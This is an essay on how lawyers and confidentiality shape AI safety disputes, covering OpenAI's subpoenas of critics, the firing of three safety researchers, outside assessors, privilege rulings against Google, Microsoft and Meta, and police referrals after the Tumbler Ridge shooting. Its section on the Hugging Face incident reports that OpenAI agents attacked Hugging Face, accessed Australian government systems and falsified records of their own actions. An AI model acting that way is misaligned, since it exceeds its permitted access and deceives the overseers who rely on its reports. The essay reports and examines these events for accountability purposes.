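Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, wrote on X in October 2025 that a sheriff's deputy had come to his home that August with a subpoena from OpenAI. Encode was lobbying for SB 53 when the subpoena arrived. Calvin said OpenAI wanted his private messages with California legislators, college students and former OpenAI employees. NBC News reported that OpenAI had subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits critical of it. Tyler Johnston, who runs one of them, the Midas Project, said OpenAI had asked about everyone his group had spoken to about the company's restructuring, including journalists and congressional offices.

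OpenAI said it needed the documents to defend itself against Elon Musk's lawsuit. Jason Kwon pointed out on X that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk in the case. He argued that OpenAI could reasonably ask who was funding and coordinating its critics. Calvin said that Musk didn't fund Encode and that OpenAI was using the lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate people.

Kwon had a fair point about funding. If Musk had secretly been paying for a campaign against OpenAI, the company would have wanted to show that to the court. But asking about funding doesn't require seeing a critic's messages to legislators about a safety bill, and those messages are much harder to connect to Musk's claims.

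Lawyers' involvement is clearer here than in most disputes over AI safety, because American lawyers can issue a subpoena in a federal lawsuit without a judge's approval. They must take reasonable steps to avoid burdening the recipient unduly. The recipient can object, but objecting may use up a large part of a small nonprofit's budget, and its contacts may stop writing to it in the meantime. It isn't public whether OpenAI's executives, its own lawyers or its outside counsel wanted the broader requests.

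Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that the subpoenas didn't seem great and that he was possibly risking his career by saying so. His post suggests that OpenAI's staff could criticise its legal tactics but weren't sure it was safe to do so.

### The October 2026 dismissals

The dispute that led to the firings was about how much of an AI model's reasoning humans can read. Many models write out their steps before answering, which lets researchers check whether a model is planning something it shouldn't. Korbak and Balesni had led a well-known paper arguing that companies should preserve this ability. In the summer of 2026, they worried that OpenAI and its competitors would adopt designs in which humans could read less of the reasoning.

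The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal report, which Hindustan Times republished as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a proposal that companies avoid such designs. He said that OpenAI had authorised him to discuss it with Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the safety nonprofit Redwood Research, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator investigating the Hugging Face attack. METR had hired Greenblatt to help, and Korbak wrote to him on OpenAI's internal Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

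On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI opened a leak investigation. Its security team called in the three researchers, among others, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Balesni said the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. They found that some of the researchers had sent him disappearing messages on Signal. About a week later OpenAI called all three to separate meetings at 2 p.m. on the same day and fired them.

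The three deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside OpenAI, and Greenblatt denies being the source of the leak. They give different accounts of what OpenAI told them.

| Researcher | Reason the researcher says OpenAI gave | Researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | How he communicated with METR, including through unapproved channels | Talking to METR was his job |
| Balesni | Talking too much to outside safety groups, with a suggestion that he had leaked secrets | He never shared company secrets |
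| Wang | Repeatedly accessing an executive's email | She had asked OpenAI to remove her access, and reported opening a sensitive email by mistake |

In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI gave him no details and that "nothing was put in writing". He also told the Journal that OpenAI's leaders had mentioned disappearing messages. Both statements can be true if those messages were part of what OpenAI meant when it referred to the way he communicated.

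On 8 October the researchers published a letter to OpenAI's board members and safety bodies. According to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, they wrote that they had coordinated with directors and senior executives when speaking to outsiders, and that their former colleagues were now afraid to speak. They urged OpenAI to bring in outside safety auditors, as promised, and to keep its models' reasoning open to monitoring. They also asked for clear rules on working with outside safety groups, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are".

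OpenAI replied the next day that its investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter", according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. It didn't say what the breach was. It denied firing anyone for raising concerns and said it agreed with the researchers about monitoring. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reported that OpenAI told NPR the three had violated its policies more than once, and not only in their work with an outside evaluator. A spokeswoman told the Journal that Signal wasn't an approved channel, but that its use wasn't the only reason for the firings. She also said the company had no problem with Wang's email access itself, which makes it harder to tell what Wang did wrong.

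### Pretext or breach

The Associated Press (2026) reported that Balesni believes OpenAI fired them "for prioritizing safety over the near-term interests of OpenAI as a corporation". In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin called OpenAI's stated reasons weak and noted that they differed from person to person although the meetings were simultaneous. He thought this made the reasons look like pretexts.

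The simultaneous meetings are fairly weak evidence of a pretext, because one investigation can find that three people broke different rules. A company worried about leaks would also probably dismiss them at once so that none could warn the others. Korbak, Balesni and Wang had criticised the direction of AI development openly for months without losing their jobs. OpenAI's public explanation, which remains vague, is better evidence of a pretext. By saying that something worse happened, the company damages the researchers' reputations and gives them nothing specific to answer.

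OpenAI said it generally keeps employment matters private. Such confidentiality partly protects the employee, though, and Balesni publicly invited the company to write to the three directly. A private letter would have respected their privacy and let them answer the charge. OpenAI may have feared that a letter would be used against it in court or reveal how it traces leaks. thezvi suggested another possible reason. Aschenbrenner says OpenAI told him exactly why it fired him in 2024, and the explanation made the company look worse.

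The disappearing messages make the dispute harder to settle, because OpenAI can't read the deleted messages and the researchers can't use them to clear their names. Korbak called disappearing messages a basic security practice, and they do protect secrets if someone steals a phone. But they also destroy records, and a company that expects lawsuits must preserve relevant evidence. OpenAI had good reason to expect lawsuits after the Hugging Face attack, so its lawyers could have objected to the setting even if nobody had leaked anything.

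No published account shows what role OpenAI's legal department had in firing the researchers. The Journal named the security investigations team, and Korbak said he met the head of safety. Lawyers very probably advised on the firings beforehand. California restricts employers from demanding access to employees' personal messages, with an exception for investigations of misconduct, so a company has an obvious reason to consult lawyers before asking someone to unlock a phone. Employment lawyers also often advise companies to put little in writing when they dismiss someone. But a lawyer who advised on how to fire the researchers may have had no part in the decision, or may have argued against it.

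SB 53 would probably only partly help the researchers. Their messages to METR and Greenblatt are not covered, because neither is an authority or a superior. Balesni's discussions with a director and a senior executive might qualify if he reasonably believed that the new designs created a specific danger of catastrophe. If he could show that these discussions contributed to his dismissal, OpenAI would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired him anyway. A lawsuit could also force OpenAI to explain its reasons, though the company could still withhold its lawyers' advice.

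On 29 October, 20 House Democrats led by Greg Casar also asked Sam Altman what the three had shared, with whom, and whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for talking to safety groups. They set a deadline of 13 November for a reply, but OpenAI doesn't appear to have published one.

### How confidentiality limits criticism

AI companies have good reasons for secrecy. On 13 October the US Department of Justice announced the arrest of Abdulrahman Alfozan, then an OpenAI engineer, on a charge of hiding a recording device in an executive meeting room. UA.News reported in *OpenAI employees warned of security gaps for years* that staff had warned the company since before ChatGPT's launch that too many people could see its code and that foreign governments might obtain it. The arrest came after the dismissals and so can't explain them, but it shows the danger is real. People who worry about AI safety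 also have reason to want strict security, because a stolen model could end up with someone who removes its safeguards.

In November OpenAI accused Apple of obtaining OpenAI's hardware plans through an employee who had joined OpenAI for six months and then returned to Apple. In the same filing, it criticized Apple for accessing former employees' personal devices and accounts to "monitor and ensnare" them, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI countersues Apple for stealing trade secrets*. Two months earlier, OpenAI had asked its own researchers to unlock their phones. The cases differ because those researchers still worked for OpenAI, but the company evidently understands why people object to an employer searching their private messages.

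A confidentiality rule can still suppress a safety warning even if it doesn't prohibit criticism. For example, a researcher who finds that a new design hides most of a model's reasoning from its monitors can call her employer reckless. But if she can't describe the design or the test results, the company can just reply that it takes safety seriously.

Vague rules discourage more speech than clear ones. A researcher who knows that she may discuss test results but not designs can discuss the results safely. If she knows only that colleagues lost their jobs over how they talked to an auditor, she will probably avoid auditors altogether. This can happen even if the company didn't intend it and had good reasons for the dismissals.

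Anthropic's October 2026 agreement with METR is clearer about what staff may discuss. Employees should share information with METR except in listed categories, one of which is model architectures. But the design of new models was also what the OpenAI researchers most wanted outsiders to examine, so an Anthropic researcher with the same worry might not be free to explain its cause to METR.

### Talking to OpenAI's new assessors

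On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other outside assessors (Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire). Korbak and Balesni had feared that the company would use their dismissal as an excuse to drop METR.

The new terms fall well short of the "employee-like access" Altman promised in September. Apollo's team of six will work at OpenAI for four months, but it may speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved. If anyone else contacts the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An employee without that approval therefore can't raise a serious concern with Apollo privately. Wang said she worried that staff would be "too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on", as The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers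 over Signal chats* reported.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticised OpenAI for choosing which staff the assessors could meet. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but Apollo's announcement supports the criticism. OpenAI told NPR that assessors could ask to speak to other employees and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. The chosen staff also benefit, because they now have explicit permission to talk to an outsider and are less likely to lose their jobs over a misunderstanding.

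The public may not learn what OpenAI employees tell Apollo. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes terms that bar Apollo from publishing information based on those conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This is a reasonable precaution against rumours, but it gives OpenAI some control over claims that only its staff could support. Apollo can say publicly when OpenAI refuses to confirm something and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to describe such limits an essential part of the agreement.

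## Whether legal review hides or brings out evidence of risk

Lawyers can affect a safety finding long before an outside assessor asks about it. They may ask a researcher to reword a report, advise against running a study, or help decide which records an investigator sees. The public examples come mostly from Google, Microsoft and Meta, and in most of them lawyers wanted less on the record. OpenAI's handling of the Hugging Face attack is the best example of a frontier developer showing damaging records to outsiders while people could still sue over them.

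### Which documents a company can withhold

Suppose a researcher finds that a chatbot encourages users who describe delusions. She sends a report to 12 colleagues and copies a product lawyer. She then asks the lawyer whether the company must tell a regulator. The lawyer answers and also suggests cutting a paragraph. The researcher repeats that suggestion to a colleague in a chat message.

If injured users sue, the company has to prove that each document it withholds is privileged, as Judge Williams explained in a 2025 ruling against Meta, *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege*.

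| Document | Can the company withhold it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The test results | No | They are facts, not advice |
| The report to 12 colleagues and a lawyer | Probably not | She was sharing research, and copying in a lawyer doesn't change that |
| Her question about the regulator, and the answer | Yes | She wanted legal advice |
| The suggestion to cut a paragraph | Depends on the court | It could be legal or business advice |
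| The chat message repeating the suggestion | Only if the suggestion is privileged | Staff can pass on legal advice inside the company |
| The report before the cut | Probably not | It existed before the lawyer commented |

The chat message may therefore be privileged even though no lawyer saw it. Some in-house lawyers open meetings by saying that the conversation is privileged. David Levine, a law professor, said that this label doesn't determine whether the conversation is privileged, according to Daily Journal's *Meta judge draws line between legal, business advice in privilege fight* (2026).

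Companies sometimes hand over a privileged document by mistake and then demand it back. If the other side objects, a judge can read the document privately before deciding. The other side doesn't need much evidence to get this private reading. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, in which authors sued over the use of their books to train Meta's AI models, the court called the bar "relatively low". The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Motion for Relief from Nondispositive Order of the Magistrate Judge* required the authors only to give a reasonable person grounds to believe that the reading might support the crime-fraud exception.

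### What the crime-fraud exception removes

In the District of Columbia, the crime-fraud exception removes privilege only if the other side shows probable cause that the client consulted a lawyer for help with a crime or fraud and misused the lawyer's services. Some courts require stronger proof. Courts have also applied the exception to other serious misconduct, such as destroying evidence.

If the researcher's manager asks a lawyer whether the law requires a report to the regulator, the answer stays privileged even if the company then reports nothing. If the manager asks for help writing a letter to convince the regulator that a cancelled test took place, the crime-fraud exception to privilege should apply. The exception depends on the client's purpose, so it should apply even if the lawyer believed the test was real.

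The crime-fraud exception also depends on timing. In *Kadrey*, Magistrate Judge Hixson (2025) refused to apply it to one of Meta's documents because the plaintiffs hadn't argued that the alleged crime was ongoing or being planned when the document was created. A developer can therefore ask its lawyers in confidence how to defend what it has already done.

Discouraging safety research is usually legal. A company that drops an optional study or softens the wording of a paper has seldom committed a crime or fraud, so the public normally learns what its lawyers said only if somebody leaks it.

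### Google's edits to AI papers

In 2020 Google introduced a "sensitive topics" review, according to Reuters' *Google told its scientists to 'strike a positive tone' in AI research* (2020). Google asked scientists to consult its legal, policy and public relations teams before working on subjects such as face analysis or sorting people by race or political affiliation. It already checked papers for trade secrets. The reporters, Dave and Dastin, quoted an internal page on which Google explained that it added the new step because "seemingly inoffensive projects" increasingly raised ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal issues.

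In at least three cases, Google asked authors not to cast its technology in a negative light. Any of the three teams could have made these requests, so they are weak evidence about lawyers in particular. Google declined to comment on the story. Jeff Dean, a senior vice-president, said the company supported scholarship on AI ethics, Techzine reported.

The evidence about lawyers is better for one of the three papers, *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*. The paper showed that outsiders could get a language model to repeat passages from its training text, which can include private details. On 8 February 2021 Nicholas Carlini, a co-author, emailed hundreds of colleagues about edits by company lawyers that he called "deeply insidious". Reuters' *Google pledges changes to research oversight after internal revolt* reported that the email showed exactly how the legal department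 had modified the paper.

Google's lawyers had an obvious reason to care about this paper. Google was building language models itself, and people whose private or copyrighted text appeared in a model's output could quote Google's own scientists in court. In the lawyers' defense, some ordinary words have a legal meaning, so a computer scientist may seem to accuse someone of breaking the law without intending to, and it is reasonable to correct that. A lawyer can do so by explaining the problem and letting the researchers find a better word. Carlini evidently didn't think the edits were corrections of that kind.

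Softening a paper's wording does less damage than changing its results, because other researchers can still repeat the experiment. Softer wording matters more for legislators and journalists, who often read only the summary.

After the protests, Google promised to change how it oversaw research and assigned Zoubin Ghahramani, a research director, to clarify the rules. He told staff, "We need to be comfortable with that discomfort", referring to research that criticised the company's own work. Carlini later left for Anthropic, partly because friction in publishing his research frustrated him, according to Willison, in *Career Update*. That friction arose at Google DeepMind after it merged with Google Brain, and may have had nothing to do with lawyers.

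### Microsoft and a deleted post

Shane Jones, an engineer at Microsoft, found a vulnerability in DALL·E 3, OpenAI's image generator. He told Microsoft, which referred him to OpenAI. In December 2023 he posted an open letter on LinkedIn asking OpenAI's board to suspend the product until the company had fixed the vulnerability. Jones said his manager then told him that Microsoft's legal team had demanded he delete the post, which he "reluctantly did" (Fortune, 2024).

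The manager also told Jones that the lawyers would follow up with an explanation. According to GeekWire, Jones wrote on 30 January 2024 that the legal department still hadn't contacted him, though he had asked repeatedly for an explanation and offered to help fix the flaw.

This is Jones's account, and he heard about the lawyers' demand from his manager. The manager may have misreported the lawyers' view, and the same doubt applies to Mira Murati's testimony about legal clearance at OpenAI. The lawyers could also have had a good reason for wanting the post removed, since publicising an unfixed flaw can help people exploit it, which is why security researchers often delay disclosure. But someone with that concern would normally want to talk to the person who found the flaw, and Jones says the lawyers never spoke to him.

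If the lawyers' demand was meant to keep the matter quiet, it failed. Jones took his concerns to the attorney general of Washington state and the US Senate's Commerce Committee. He also wrote to Microsoft's board and urged the company to take its own image generator off the market until it was safer. By then he was also complaining about the lawyers' demand.

### Meta's research on teenagers

The most detailed evidence comes from lawsuits over the effects of Facebook and Instagram on teenagers. The lawsuits don't concern AI models, but Meta is also a frontier AI developer, and its lawyers could give its AI researchers similar advice.

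The District of Columbia sued Meta in October 2023, alleging that it had misled consumers. Meta handed over four documents and then demanded them back as privileged. The documents contained messages between researchers about company lawyers' advice from November 2022 to July 2023. Many related lawsuits had been under way in federal court since October 2022, so the lawyers knew that opponents might ask for the research.

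According to Williams, who read the documents privately, two of them relayed advice to remove parts of a study showing that Meta knew about teenagers' developmental vulnerability, because government investigators could use it. Another described lawyers' efforts to block or redesign research on harm to teenagers' mental health. The fourth was about changes to a presentation on harmful content that researchers planned to give executives.

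In October 2025 Judge Williams ruled that the crime-fraud exception applied and gave Meta seven days to produce the documents. She found probable cause to believe that Meta had sought and followed advice to obscure its liability, but said in a footnote that she wasn't deciding whether it had done so. Meta disagreed with the ruling and said that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed", according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*.

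Meta also won an argument about its public statements. In 2021 its president of global affairs had denied that the company hid research it had commissioned. The District argued that Meta could therefore no longer keep its lawyers' messages secret. Williams disagreed, because a general denial doesn't reveal any particular legal advice. So if an AI executive tells reporters that the company never suppresses safety research, the company probably keeps privilege over messages that might contradict the claim.

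In January 2026, Williams refused to reconsider her decision and accused Meta of "sleight of hand" in how it described the messages (Curley, 2026, *Meta Can't Revisit Order Blocking Clawback Of Attorney Docs*). Within two weeks, two California courts had looked at the same four documents and reached the opposite result.

| Court | Did the exception apply? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| District of Columbia Superior Court | Yes | Meta had probably used legal advice to obscure its liability |
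| Federal court in Northern California | No | Meta still had the earlier versions of the research |
| Los Angeles County Superior Court | No | Nobody had shown that Meta destroyed or concealed evidence |

The federal court read the messages less harshly than Williams had. Berman (2026), in *An Attorney-Client Communication Advising Spoliation is Not Privileged*, explains that the first two documents discussed a possible change to a study proposal, which Meta didn't make. The third was about redesigning the study, and the messages in dispute didn't mention altering evidence. Meta changed the presentation after its lawyers suggested edits, but it had kept the earlier slides.

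The court ordered Meta to produce the earlier versions it had kept but not handed over. The plaintiffs could then see what had changed between drafts without reading the lawyers' advice. The court could reconsider if the earlier versions turned out not to exist. In May 2026, Magistrate Judge Peter Kang again let Meta withhold lawyers' messages about a slide deck but ordered it to produce the original deck, according to Daily Journal's *Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta privilege claims in social media MDL* (2026).

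Two business groups, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and NetChoice, criticized Williams's ruling in their *Brief Amici Curiae of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States* (2026). They argued that almost any advice about legal risk makes a company's liability harder to prove, so an exception for "obfuscating" liability could cover most of what company lawyers do. For example, lawyers routinely tell staff not to present one person's guess as the company's conclusion and not to write "this is negligence" in their notes. The groups also complained that Williams had refused to consider sworn statements from the employees involved, which the federal court did consider.

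The groups are right that "obfuscation" is a vague test, and a company that can't predict which legal advice will stay confidential may seek less of it. But their examples are about inaccurate wording, whereas Williams described lawyers who wanted researchers to remove evidence of what Meta knew because it might help investigators. Making a document accurate doesn't require removing such evidence.

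In July 2026, the District of Columbia Court of Appeals denied Meta's request to overrule Williams but didn't fully endorse her reasoning. Meta had asked for a writ of mandamus, an extraordinary order to a lower court. The appeals court said it would grant the writ only if the record "clearly and indisputably foreclosed" Williams's conclusion, according to MLex's *DC Court of Appeals denies Meta petition to keep documents confidential* (2026).

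The California approach works fairly well when a lawyer edits existing work, but much worse when a lawyer stops a study from starting, because there are no earlier results to compare. Stopping a study is the most effective way to suppress a finding and the hardest to detect. The Los Angeles court held that advice about a client's future research is privileged as long as nobody destroys evidence or conceals it in litigation, so opponents can point out that the company didn't do the research, but they can't see whether a lawyer was the reason.

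At an August 2026 trial, four states accusing Meta of misleading the public wanted to call Jason Sattizahn, a former Meta researcher, to testify that company lawyers had pushed him to change his findings. Meta argued that privilege covered those conversations, but federal judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to impose a general bar on his testimony. "Lawyers who give business advice cannot shield business advice even when it involves risk," she said. In her view, a lawyer's comments on ongoing research are business advice.

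If other judges agree, researchers could testify about much of what AI companies' lawyers say about safety tests, including advice not to run them. The parties wouldn't need the crime-fraud exception, because the comments wouldn't be privileged. Gonzalez Rogers also explained that even if a lawyer's privileged advice changes a report before publication, the researcher can generally still testify about what was in the original.

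Her comments may have limited effect, though. She said she would decide on each conversation separately, and she ruled one document protected because it was entirely a lawyer's legal opinion. She also doubted that Sattizahn's testimony was relevant, since he had studied virtual reality and the case was about social media. California's state courts apply a different standard, and a state judge in Los Angeles had already restricted what he could say. So a lawyer in San Francisco who tells a researcher to drop a test can't know which court will decide whether their conversation stays secret.

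### What OpenAI let outsiders see

On 26 August 2026 OpenAI published a 37-page report on how its agents had attacked Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reported that METR and Redwood Research published their own 91-page analysis the same day. The analysis was fairly damaging to OpenAI. For example, the investigators found that some agents had falsified parts of the records of their own actions.

In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) set out the terms they had agreed with OpenAI on 29 July.

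| Subject | What the investigators got |
|---|---|
| Period | 26 June to 13 July, chosen by OpenAI |
| Questions | Seven, mostly about what the agents did and why |
| Excluded | The effectiveness of safeguards, the extent of the break-in, and OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes |
| Time | Six days at OpenAI's offices |
| Records | About 1,300 transcripts of agents' reasoning and actions, and most of the messages the agents exchanged |
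| People | In-depth conversations with nine researchers |
| Publication | They could describe the scope and terms, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information |
| Payment | None, apart from free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis |

A lawyer thinking only about lawsuits might have advised OpenAI against showing the transcripts to outsiders. Most of them probably weren't privileged, but a plaintiff would normally have to file a case and fight to get them, and OpenAI shared them within weeks. It also invited the investigators back twice after an initial two-day visit. OpenAI had at first given them about 285 transcripts, which it selected by searching for signs of the break-in. On the last visit they got nearly 1,200, selected by whether an agent had used the main message board, and they substantially revised their report as a result.

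The excluded questions matter most for OpenAI's liability. Hugging Face's lawyers would care more about whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate and how far the agents got than about why the agents cooperated. OpenAI also asked the investigators to examine whether the test had contributed to the agents' behaviour. That was a sensible scientific question, since many of the tasks were impossible, but the answer could also shift some blame away from OpenAI's supervision.

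There are innocent explanations for the narrow scope. Six days was barely enough for the seven questions, and the investigators had to rely heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts. METR and Redwood had proposed versions of six of the questions. OpenAI also brought in outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate its main findings, according to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. If OpenAI's lawyers commissioned that work, CrowdStrike's working papers may be privileged even though OpenAI has published the conclusions.

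The August investigators had less access than METR had called for after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. The Decoder reported that METR wanted independent researchers to lead or review investigations of serious incidents, and to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. The investigators couldn't run the main model behind the attack, though OpenAI told them its own researchers couldn't either.

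OpenAI's right to remove information could have made the analysis useless, but the investigators could partly guard against this by stating at the top of their report whether OpenAI had removed anything important without an agreed description of it. They wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond the cuts they noted. In one of those cuts, OpenAI removed information about how it had trained and used the main model, to protect its intellectual property.

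OpenAI also commented on the draft, and the investigators changed its structure, emphasis and tone in response. It isn't public whether lawyers wrote any of those comments. Some of the edits may have resembled the ones Carlini complained about at Google, but readers of the METR and Redwood report could at least learn from it that the company had asked for changes.

Lawyers very probably negotiated the agreement, because a company is unlikely to let outsiders read such records without a contract. But the published terms don't show whether the lawyers encouraged the investigation, limited it, or did both. A cautious lawyer could support an outside investigation but insist on a narrow scope.

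### Incidents that outsiders hear about late

One question the August investigation left out was whether the attack belonged to a broader pattern of similar incidents. In September, the public learned that the models had accessed Australian government systems in June. This doesn't show that OpenAI knew about that access when it agreed the investigation's scope in July. But even a careful reader of both August reports could have thought the Hugging Face attack was more isolated than it was.

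A delay like this may happen because the company doesn't notice for weeks what its model has done, which is a failure of monitoring and usually not the lawyers' fault. Or the company may notice and then take time to tell the people affected. Lawyers are much more likely to be involved in this second kind of delay, since they normally advise on notification. They may want to confirm the facts first, because a wrong statement to a government can create a new legal problem. They may also prefer to wait because an early admission helps anyone who wants to sue.

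The public doesn't know what part lawyers played in the timing of the Australian disclosure. OpenAI could let outsiders judge the delay while keeping its lawyers' advice confidential. For each incident, a developer could publish when the model acted, when staff first noticed, when they told the legal department, and when the company told the victim. These dates are facts, so privilege generally wouldn't stop a court from ordering a company to reveal them.

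## Whether to report dangerous users to the police

When a chatbot user describes shooting people, the company has to decide whether to tell the police. At OpenAI, the legal department reportedly wanted to contact the police less often than the company's investigators did. Few accounts of safety disputes include the lawyers' position, so this one is unusually useful, although it relies on unnamed sources.

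### A meeting about ten users

In May 2026, Wells reported the dispute in the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI employees have raised alarms internally over failures to alert law enforcement*. According to a summary by Mint, staff from investigations, operations, product policy and legal met in the summer of 2025 to discuss about ten cases and work out when OpenAI should contact the police. The company usually referred 15 to 30 cases a year, and the investigators wanted to refer far more. The legal team argued for more user privacy, a view Sam Altman had reportedly also expressed internally.

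OpenAI had already reported a high-school student in Tennessee who seemed to be planning a school shooting. Staff also debated whether to report a teenager in Texas who role-played shooting his teachers and classmates for hours at a time. He had uploaded pictures of himself with a gun and a map of his school. OpenAI's leaders decided not to contact the police, and employees don't know of any violence he has committed since.

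People who lose an argument at work are more likely to describe it to a journalist, so the sources may have favoured the investigators. The lawyers agreed with Altman, which fits the view that counsel follow their leaders, but they could also have reached that opinion independently or persuaded him of it.

### The case for fewer referrals

Mint's summary attributes only the privacy argument to the lawyers. Privacy law is one of several grounds a careful lawyer could have given for it. The federal Stored Communications Act generally bars companies that carry or store the public's messages from giving the contents to the government without a warrant or similar order, with an exception for emergencies involving a danger of death or serious injury. OpenAI (2024) used almost the same test in its policy on answering police requests. It isn't clear that the Act covers chatbot conversations, because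 the user is writing to the company's own product instead of another person. An unsure lawyer would still want evidence of an emergency before handing over a chat, which may be one reason OpenAI's rule for its own referrals required an "imminent" risk.

False alarms are a bigger problem. Suppose a million users a year describe shootings in detail, and 20 of them go on to attack someone. Reviewers flag 18 of the 20 and only 1% of the rest. If OpenAI reported everyone they flagged, the police would visit 18 dangerous people and about 10,000 harmless ones. These figures are invented, but real attackers are so rare that even very good reviewers would mostly report people who were never going to hurt anyone.

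An unnecessary police visit can do harm. OpenAI pointed to the distress that a young person and their family feel when police turn up unannounced. The visit could go much worse if armed officers startle someone in a mental health crisis. Users who expect their chats to reach the police may also stop mentioning violent thoughts, and then the chatbot can't direct them to help. Some people outside the company share these worries. Michael Geist, a Canadian law professor, responded to the Tumbler Ridge shooting with a column titled *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (Geist, 2026).

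Lawyers might also worry that monitoring creates liability. Under American law, someone who volunteers to protect others can sometimes be liable for doing it carelessly. A company that reviews more chats has more chances to miss a threat, and its records will show that it looked. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026) describes a California lawsuit in which a woman says OpenAI deactivated her stalker's account for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity and restored it the next day after a human review. If that is true, the review is some of her best evidence against the company. The risk of being sued over a careless review is a good reason to review chats carefully, but it gives a company little reason to avoid calling the police once a reviewer has found a threat.

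### The case for more referrals

The investigators weren't proposing to report everyone who writes about violence. Even ten times as many referrals would have meant only a few hundred a year, all chosen by people who had examined the conversations. OpenAI could also have told the police how uncertain it was and let them decide whether to visit, call or do nothing.

Police, doctors and schools often have information that an AI company lacks and can't get by rereading a user's chat. A chat that looks like dark fiction to a company reviewer may look very different to an officer who knows that the user has just acquired a rifle.

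If OpenAI only bans a user, it may lose track of them, because they can open another account or switch to a competitor's chatbot. Privacy is a weaker objection to calling the police once OpenAI's staff have read the messages, although most people would mind a police visit much more than a stranger reading their chats.

### Tumbler Ridge

In June 2025 OpenAI's automated systems flagged the account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, who had described scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT over several days. About a dozen employees discussed her messages, and some urged senior managers to contact the Canadian police, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*. OpenAI banned the account but didn't report her. A spokeswoman later said her activity hadn't met the company's threshold for contacting police,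 a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others".

Van Rootselaar opened a second account, which OpenAI says it discovered only after the attack. She kept discussing firearms and fantasies about mass shootings with ChatGPT until February 2026, according to Mother Jones' *ChatGPT helped “sadistic” school shooter build 3D-printed weapons* (2026). On 10 February she killed her mother and half-brother at home, then five pupils and an education assistant at the local secondary school, and then herself. Another 27 people were wounded, according to the Government of British Columbia (2026).

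Press reports attribute the decision not to call the police to OpenAI's leaders, not its lawyers. Mint's summary doesn't place Van Rootselaar's case among the ten that staff discussed at the summer meeting. According to Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, survivors instead alleged in September that the global affairs team, led by the political strategist Chris Lehane, had overruled the investigators and that Altman had ratified the decision. They made the allegation "on information and belief", meaning they believed it but didn't have first-hand knowledge.

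Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said it was "absolutely false" that Lehane had been involved. He told Bond that the investigators and the legal department both report to him, and that these teams set and apply the standards for referrals. If they worked the same way in June 2025, OpenAI's lawyers helped write the rule that kept the company from calling the police, even if none of them decided this case. A dispute between the two teams would normally go to Kwon, formerly the company's top lawyer.

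OpenAI changed its criteria soon after the shooting became public. In a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, OpenAI said it could now refer a user even if they hadn't discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. It said it would report the June 2025 account if it found that account today. OpenAI also wrote that it had been refining the criteria with outside experts for several months, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police*. So that work seems to have begun before the attack, and OpenAI could have used it to recheck accounts it had recently banned.

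Altman apologised to the town in April for not alerting the police. Seven families sued that month, 30 more plaintiffs followed in early September, and British Columbia's government sued on 21 September. The province claims that "one telephone call" to the police could have prevented the attack, according to Narcity's *B.C. sues OpenAI, says one call could have prevented Tumbler Ridge*. This is possible but hard to prove. Officers who visited in June, eight months before the attack, might have found a teenager who said she was writing fiction. They might also have found weapons, or spoken to doctors who knew about her psychiatric hospitalisations.

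OpenAI's lawyers are asking the court to keep her full chat history sealed, arguing that releasing it could harm the Canadian police investigation. The province and the school district replied that this would hide more than 4,000 pages, and suggested blacking out only the sensitive parts, according to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026). OpenAI is also challenging an order from British Columbia's privacy commissioner to produce documents (The Canadian Press, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026). Until the June messages are public, outsiders can't properly judge whether the employees who wanted to call the police had the better argument.

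### Whether the law requires a warning

A duty to warn is a legal obligation to tell a possible victim, or the police, about a danger from someone else. American law doesn't usually impose one on strangers, so someone who overhears a threat on a bus can stay silent without having to compensate the victim.

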